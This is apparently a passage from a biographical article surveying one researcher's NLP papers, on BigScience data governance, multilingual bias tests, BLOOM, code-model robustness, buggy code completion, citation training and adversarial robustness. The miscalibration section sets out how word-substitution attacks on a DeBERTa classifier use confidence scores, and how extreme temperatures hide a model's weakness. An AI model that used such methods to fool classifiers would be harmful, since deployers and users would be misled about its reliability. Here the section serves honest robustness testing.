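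Tan's published work on the control of AI systems concerns accidents and poor supervision. He does not appear to have published a view on existential risk from AI, or on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

### BigScience and control over data

BigScience, the open language-model project, started in 2021 and lasted a year and a half (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022, *BigScience*). It trained its multilingual model on a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered, and the project had 30 working groups (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). Tan co-chaired the group on tokenization, which was also the subject of his earlier work on BITE.

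Tan and six other members explained the project's aims in *NLP needs to be open*, a 2021 opinion article in VentureBeat. They objected that large technology companies held the best models and gave many academics little or no access, so outsiders could not study the models' limits and biases. They wanted NLP to follow particle physics, where researchers share large facilities such as CERN. Such access would complement black-box testing, which can show a regulator from outputs alone that a product fails some users. Researchers who want to know why it fails will often need the model and its training data.

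Opening up the data raises its own problem, because other people wrote it. Some BigScience participants, especially those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, warned that fully open data could lead to exploitation. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, proposed a structure that would give the people behind the text more say. Tan was one of 21 authors and did his part before joining AWS. The structure divides the powers over data as follows:

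| Role | Who might fill it | Powers and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-holders | Social media users, newspapers | Decide whether to share their data and can ask for its removal |
| Providers | Companies, archives, research groups | Supply data and set conditions on its use, as far as their own rights allow |
| Hosts | Institutions in different countries | Choose which data to hold, control access and delete data after a valid request |
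| Modelers | Teams that train language models | Request data and use it within the agreed conditions, without passing it on |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Representatives of all the other roles | Provides a place for discussion, standard licences and shared tools |
| Helpers | Lawyers, advocacy groups | Advise on local law and on the effects on communities |

Contracts connect these roles. Each party must pass on the restrictions it received, so a newspaper's ban on commercial use would still bind the team that trains a model on its articles. The Data Stewardship Organization signs none of the contracts, but it offers a standard licence to providers who cannot afford a lawyer. Other providers, such as an indigenous community, can write their own.

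The ban on passing data on is essential to the plan because copies of a freely downloadable dataset may circulate for years after someone has asked for personal information to be removed. Under the proposal, the data stay with the hosts, and modelers may have to fetch a fresh version after a fixed period. As a result, other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on exactly the same data. Deleting text from a host's dataset also does not change a model that has already learned from it. Jernite and colleagues recognise that models can memorise personal information and want hosts to reduce that risk when they share data, but their removal procedure applies to datasets.

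In a passage close to Tan's own research, the authors criticise NLP researchers for calling dialect and social media text "noisy" and prestigious varieties "clean". They want speakers of all varieties to have a say in decisions about data.

### Testing for bias in many languages

The BigScience members who worked on bias found that most tests of language models suited only English and American or British culture. *You Reap What You Sow* (Talat, Névéol et al., 2022), which Tan wrote with 15 others, reported that only seven of the largest language models of the time had been evaluated for bias by their creators. Translating English tests would not solve the problem, because the translations would still test for English-speaking countries' stereotypes. The idea that parental leave is for mothers, for instance, is a stereotype in the United States but much less relevant in Sweden, where parents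 share the leave.

Talat and colleagues made three recommendations:

- Researchers should document what a bias test covers, which group it is meant to protect and who created it.
- They should look beyond gender, and consider how several parts of a person's identity combine. In India, people of the same caste can have very different experiences depending on their class and gender.
- They should build tests for each language and culture, with help from people who have experienced the harms.

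The second and third recommendations work against the authors' wish to compare results across languages, because a test that fits Indian caste prejudice closely will have no exact Swedish equivalent. A later survey of the field, *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), found that researchers mostly measure bias and rarely go on to reduce it.

The project's model, BLOOM, came out in 2022 with 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its training data covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao and colleagues name Tan among 35 "Major Contributors" and list him under the dataset, tokenization and evaluation work. Hundreds of people contributed, so readers can infer little about any one contributor from BLOOM's results.

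Those results varied greatly by language. On a version of BLEU, BLOOM scored 45.6 translating from French to English, while M2M-100, a much smaller model built for translation, scored 37.2. From Swahili to Yoruba, both models scored only 1.3. BLOOM's training data included both African languages, but Le Scao and colleagues describe them as under-represented in it.

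## Research at AWS on code models, robustness measurement and citations

At AWS, Tan continued to test how models fail when their inputs are changed, but he worked largely with models that write computer code. Code suits this kind of test because it can be run to check whether it works, whereas a person has to judge a translation or an essay. The models in these papers all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now only of historical interest.

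### ReCode

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether code-writing models still produced working code when harmless details of their prompts changed. Such a prompt usually contains a function's name and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, and sometimes the first few lines of the function's code. Tan was eighth of 14 authors, and the paper appeared in 2023 at ACL, a leading NLP conference.

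The team collected more than 30 changes that could plausibly occur in real programming:

- in docstrings, typing errors, synonyms, or a translation into German and back
- in function names, a different style, such as `findCharLong` for `find_char_long`
- in syntax, a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop, a renamed variable, or added code that never runs
- in format, blank lines, tabs in place of spaces, or a long line split in two

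The docstring changes came from NL-Augmenter, the public collection Tan had helped organise. One varies word endings much as Morpheus does, so that "Write a function to find all words" becomes "Writes a functions to found all word". Unlike Morpheus, ReCode makes its changes at random, because the team thought searching for the most damaging ones would take more computation and produce less natural prompts.

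Five annotators who knew Python compared 150 pairs of original and altered prompts. For 90% of the pairs, most annotators thought the meaning was exactly the same. They also rated how natural the prompts were, from 0 to 1. The originals averaged 0.92. The altered prompts scored lower, averaging 0.75 to 0.80, mainly because of the typing errors.

To score a model, the team made five random versions of each prompt for each kind of change. Under their main measure, Robust Pass, a model gets credit for a task only if its code passes the task's tests for all five versions. A model that solves four of the five gets no credit, although its average is 80%. Robust Drop measures the share of its original score that the model loses. Robust Relative counts the tasks on which the result flips in either direction, including those the model solves only after the prompt is changed.

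The published scores are stricter still, because they combine all the changes in a group. With ten docstring changes and five versions of each, a model has to succeed 50 times to get credit for one task. If it had an independent 98% chance each time, it would get credit for only 36% of tasks. A model that rarely fails in daily use can therefore get a low score. The prompts whose meaning did change also have a large effect on the scores, since one misleading version is enough to make a model fail a task. In one example, a synonym change turned "string", a programmer's word for a piece of text, into "chain".

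The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, before and after the changes. Each model has about six billion parameters, and this version of CodeGen had extra training on Python. The scores before the changes are higher in the syntax and format tests because the prompt includes the first half of a correct solution.

| What changed | CodeGen | InCoder | GPT-J |
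|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 26.2 → 10.4 | 15.2 → 6.7 | 12.2 → 3.7 |
| Function name | 26.2 → 14.6 | 15.2 → 9.8 | 12.2 → 7.3 |
| Syntax | 51.8 → 15.2 | 32.3 → 7.9 | 25.0 → 7.9 |
| Format | 51.8 → 27.4 | 32.3 → 17.1 | 25.0 → 10.4 |

CodeGen solved the most tasks both before and after the changes, which Wang and colleagues thought might be due to its more varied training data. They also concluded that it did worse than InCoder and GPT-J relative to its starting score, but their figures support this only in part. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, this CodeGen model lost a smaller share of its score than either of them in all four groups. More of its results flipped, but a model that solves more tasks also has more correct answers that can become wrong.

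Changes to syntax lowered scores the most. On MBPP, the largest CodeGen model fell from 57.1% to 3.8%. The drop is striking even given the strict scoring, because renaming a variable or rewriting a loop does not affect what a program does.

### Unfinished code that may contain a bug

ReCode's changes left correct code correct, but programmers also ask for suggestions after they have made a mistake. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Tan was third of the paper's seven authors.

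A potential bug is code in an unfinished program that is likely to cause an error once the program is complete. Suppose a function reports whether a bank account that starts at zero is ever overdrawn. Deposits are positive numbers and withdrawals are negative, so each should be added to the balance with `balance += op`. If the programmer types `balance -= op` instead, the stored balance has the wrong sign. The function could still work if the next line checked for a balance above zero, but a model that adds the usual check for a balance below zero produces a broken program.

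The team built two datasets. For buggy-HumanEval, they introduced potential bugs by changing operators, as in the bank example. For buggy-FixEval, they used mistakes people made when attempting programming problems, so it better reflects practice. On buggy-HumanEval, a single potential bug cut the pass rate of a two-billion-parameter CodeGen model by more than half.

Dinh and colleagues then tried to fix the problem without retraining the models. They tried deleting the unfinished code and starting again, rewriting suspicious lines before completing the program, and completing the program before running a repair model on it. A large performance gap remained, and the repairs could make results worse when the original code was correct. This is a serious drawback because a code editor has no advance information about whether the programmer has made a mistake.

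Dingmin Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) retrained the models instead in a follow-up, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Joint Rewriting and Completion of Code with Potential Bugs*. Tan was fourth of five authors. The team taught InCoder, CodeGen and StarCoder to treat unfinished code as a hint they could revise while completing the program, either in one pass or through repeated attempts. The researchers trained and tested the models on code they had altered to behave differently and on code the models had produced themselves. The retrained models passed more tests than earlier methods and coped with both buggy and clean code. They also kept most of the programmer's code, which the team measured because a model could otherwise do well by discarding it.

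A more recent study, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), gave seven models code to complete in places where programmers had made mistakes before. GPT-4 got 12.27% of these completions right, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. Across the seven models, correct and buggy completions were about equally common, and 44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones. Existing methods of cleaning up the output did little to reduce the errors, much as Dinh and colleagues had found. The two studies are not directly comparable, because in the newer one the likely bug is in the code the model has yet to write. It also covers no model newer than GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about current coding systems.

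### Miscalibration and false robustness

ReCode's strict scoring can make a model look worse than its users would find it. Tests that search for damaging changes can instead make a model look better than it is, by missing failures. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily this happens. Tan was joint first author with Vyas Raina, a Cambridge researcher who did the work while at Amazon.

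Consider a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It gives each class a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

Here l_c is the score for class c, the sum runs over all classes, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Lowering the temperature pushes the top probability towards 1 and raising it brings the probabilities closer together, but the same class always has the highest probability. A model is miscalibrated if its confidence does not match how often it is right, for example if it is 99% confident but right only 80% of the time.

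Suppose the scores for one review are 4 for positive and 2 for negative, which gives a confidence of 0.88 in "positive". An attacker replaces a word, and the scores move to 3.5 and 2.2. Confidence falls to 0.79, so the attacker keeps the new word and looks for another word to replace. Now suppose the developer sets the temperature to 0.01, which multiplies every score by 100. The scores are 400 and 200 before the change and 350 and 220 after it, and both confidences round to 1. The attacker can no longer use confidence to find out which changes are useful, so the search fails. But the model is just as easy to fool, because any sentence that changes the ordinary model's answer also changes this one's.

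The team tested this on film reviews with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that got 88.96% of unaltered reviews right. They deliberately lowered the temperature of one copy. They trained another with DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that had shown promise on images but turned out to make models overconfident. The table gives accuracy under four published attacks, before and after the team corrected the models' calibration.

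| Attack | Ordinary model | Low temperature | Low temperature, corrected | DDi-AT | DDi-AT, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39 | 37.71 | 31.39 | 39.18 | 31.80 |
| TextFooler | 17.82 | 54.35 | 17.82 | 56.54 | 18.36 |
| PWWS | 20.42 | 59.29 | 20.45 | 61.07 | 23.08 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11 | 65.60 | 21.64 | 66.73 | 22.89 |

Almost all of the apparent gain disappeared. The team traced DDi-AT's overconfidence to gradient normalization, a step that rescales the updates during training. Adding this step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under PWWS to 53.03%, but it fell back to 21.36% after correction. A developer who adds this seemingly minor step could therefore produce a false gain by accident.

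To make the correction, a tester finds the temperature at which the model's confidence best fits a set of labelled examples. The tester runs the attack on a copy with that temperature, then tries the resulting sentences on the original model. This requires the model's raw scores, which cannot be recovered from probabilities rounded to 1. Simple calibration failed on models with extremely low confidence. For these, the team searched for the temperature at which an attack was most effective, which worked better but took much longer.

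Raina and colleagues also found a training method that does make models more robust. They trained with a temperature of 200, which squeezes the probabilities together, so the model has to push its scores further apart. An attacker then has to move the scores further to change the answer. After correction, accuracy under PWWS rose from 21.36% to 31.49%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. This real gain of about ten points was far smaller than the false gains in the table.

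These results cast doubt on any earlier claim of robustness that was tested with a search-based attack without checking the model's calibration. They do not show that adversarial training is useless, since three standard methods without gradient normalization raised accuracy under PWWS by three to six points, and the two whose confidence the team reported were about as confident as the ordinary model. The doubt also applies to Tan's own 2020 papers, in which he and his co-authors evaluated their repaired models by running Morpheus again. Raina and colleagues did not retest those models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain. ReCode avoids the problem because it makes random changes and runs the resulting code.

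Scores can mislead even when nobody is attacking the model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws on three years of maintaining a widely used testing library. On one set of science questions, Mistral-7B's score rose from 50.1% to 72.4% when one common prompt style was replaced with another, while the same change lowered the older GPT-NeoX-20B's score from 38.0% to 26.6%. Biderman and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exact prompts and code and report the uncertainty in their scores. Tan was 25th of 30 authors, in the alphabetical part of the list, so his share of the work is unclear.

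### Answers with citations

Tan's other main paper from 2024, *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, is about helping readers check a model's answers. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, a Llama 2 model credited Lionel Messi with 1,281 goals and cited a passage that attributed them to Pelé. Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained models to avoid such errors. Rami Aly did the work as an intern at AWS, and Tan was the third of four authors.

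Good training examples were scarce, so the team started with only four and had the model produce more. They used a factual consistency model, a smaller model that estimates whether a passage supports a statement, to pick out the good ones. The training loop works as follows:

1. The language model writes several answers to each of many questions, using passages from a search system and citing them. The program also swaps some citations to add variety.
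2. The consistency model checks whether the cited passages support each sentence, whether each citation is needed, and whether the answer covers the expected facts. The program discards answers that score too low.
3. The team fine-tunes the language model on the remaining answers and the original four. Words that matter most to the consistency check, such as names, count for more in this training than words like "of".
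4. The improved model writes new answers, and the loop repeats until the share of acceptable answers stops rising.

The team measured citation F1, which combines how well the citations support an answer with how relevant they are, on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over three models and two sets of questions, their method scored 34.1 points higher than giving the same models examples in the prompt, 15.5 higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the four examples, and 10.5 higher than ChatGPT. The 34.1-point gap is in large part because one model, Mistral-Instruct, scored only about 20 when prompted. On one set of questions, though, ChatGPT scored 73.1 and the retrained Llama model 70.4.

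These automatic scores have a weakness because one model is scoring another's output. When the team used the same consistency model for training and scoring, the citation score was suspiciously high. In the main experiments, they used different models for the two tasks and also asked people to judge 180 answers. In the human evaluation, their method scored 91.5 for citations, compared with 72.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the improvement more believable.

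Better citations did not always make answers more useful. On questions for which the search system often found poor passages, people rated the new method's answers 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.13 for ordinary fine-tuning. The model's answers stayed close to the sources even when the sources contained little useful information. Aly and colleagues suggest training the model to decline to answer when no passage is relevant. A statement can also match its cited source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. Training took almost 14 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about one hour for ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model ran just as fast.

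### Other and later papers

The bibliography dblp also lists a 2023 paper on fairness in recommender systems, *Automatic Feature Fairness in Recommendation via Adversaries*, which Tan wrote with Min-Yen Kan and three others. The ACL Anthology's author page lists no papers by Tan after 2024, but it also leaves out the NeurIPS paper on potential bugs, so he may have published elsewhere since then. He may also have done work that Amazon has not made public.
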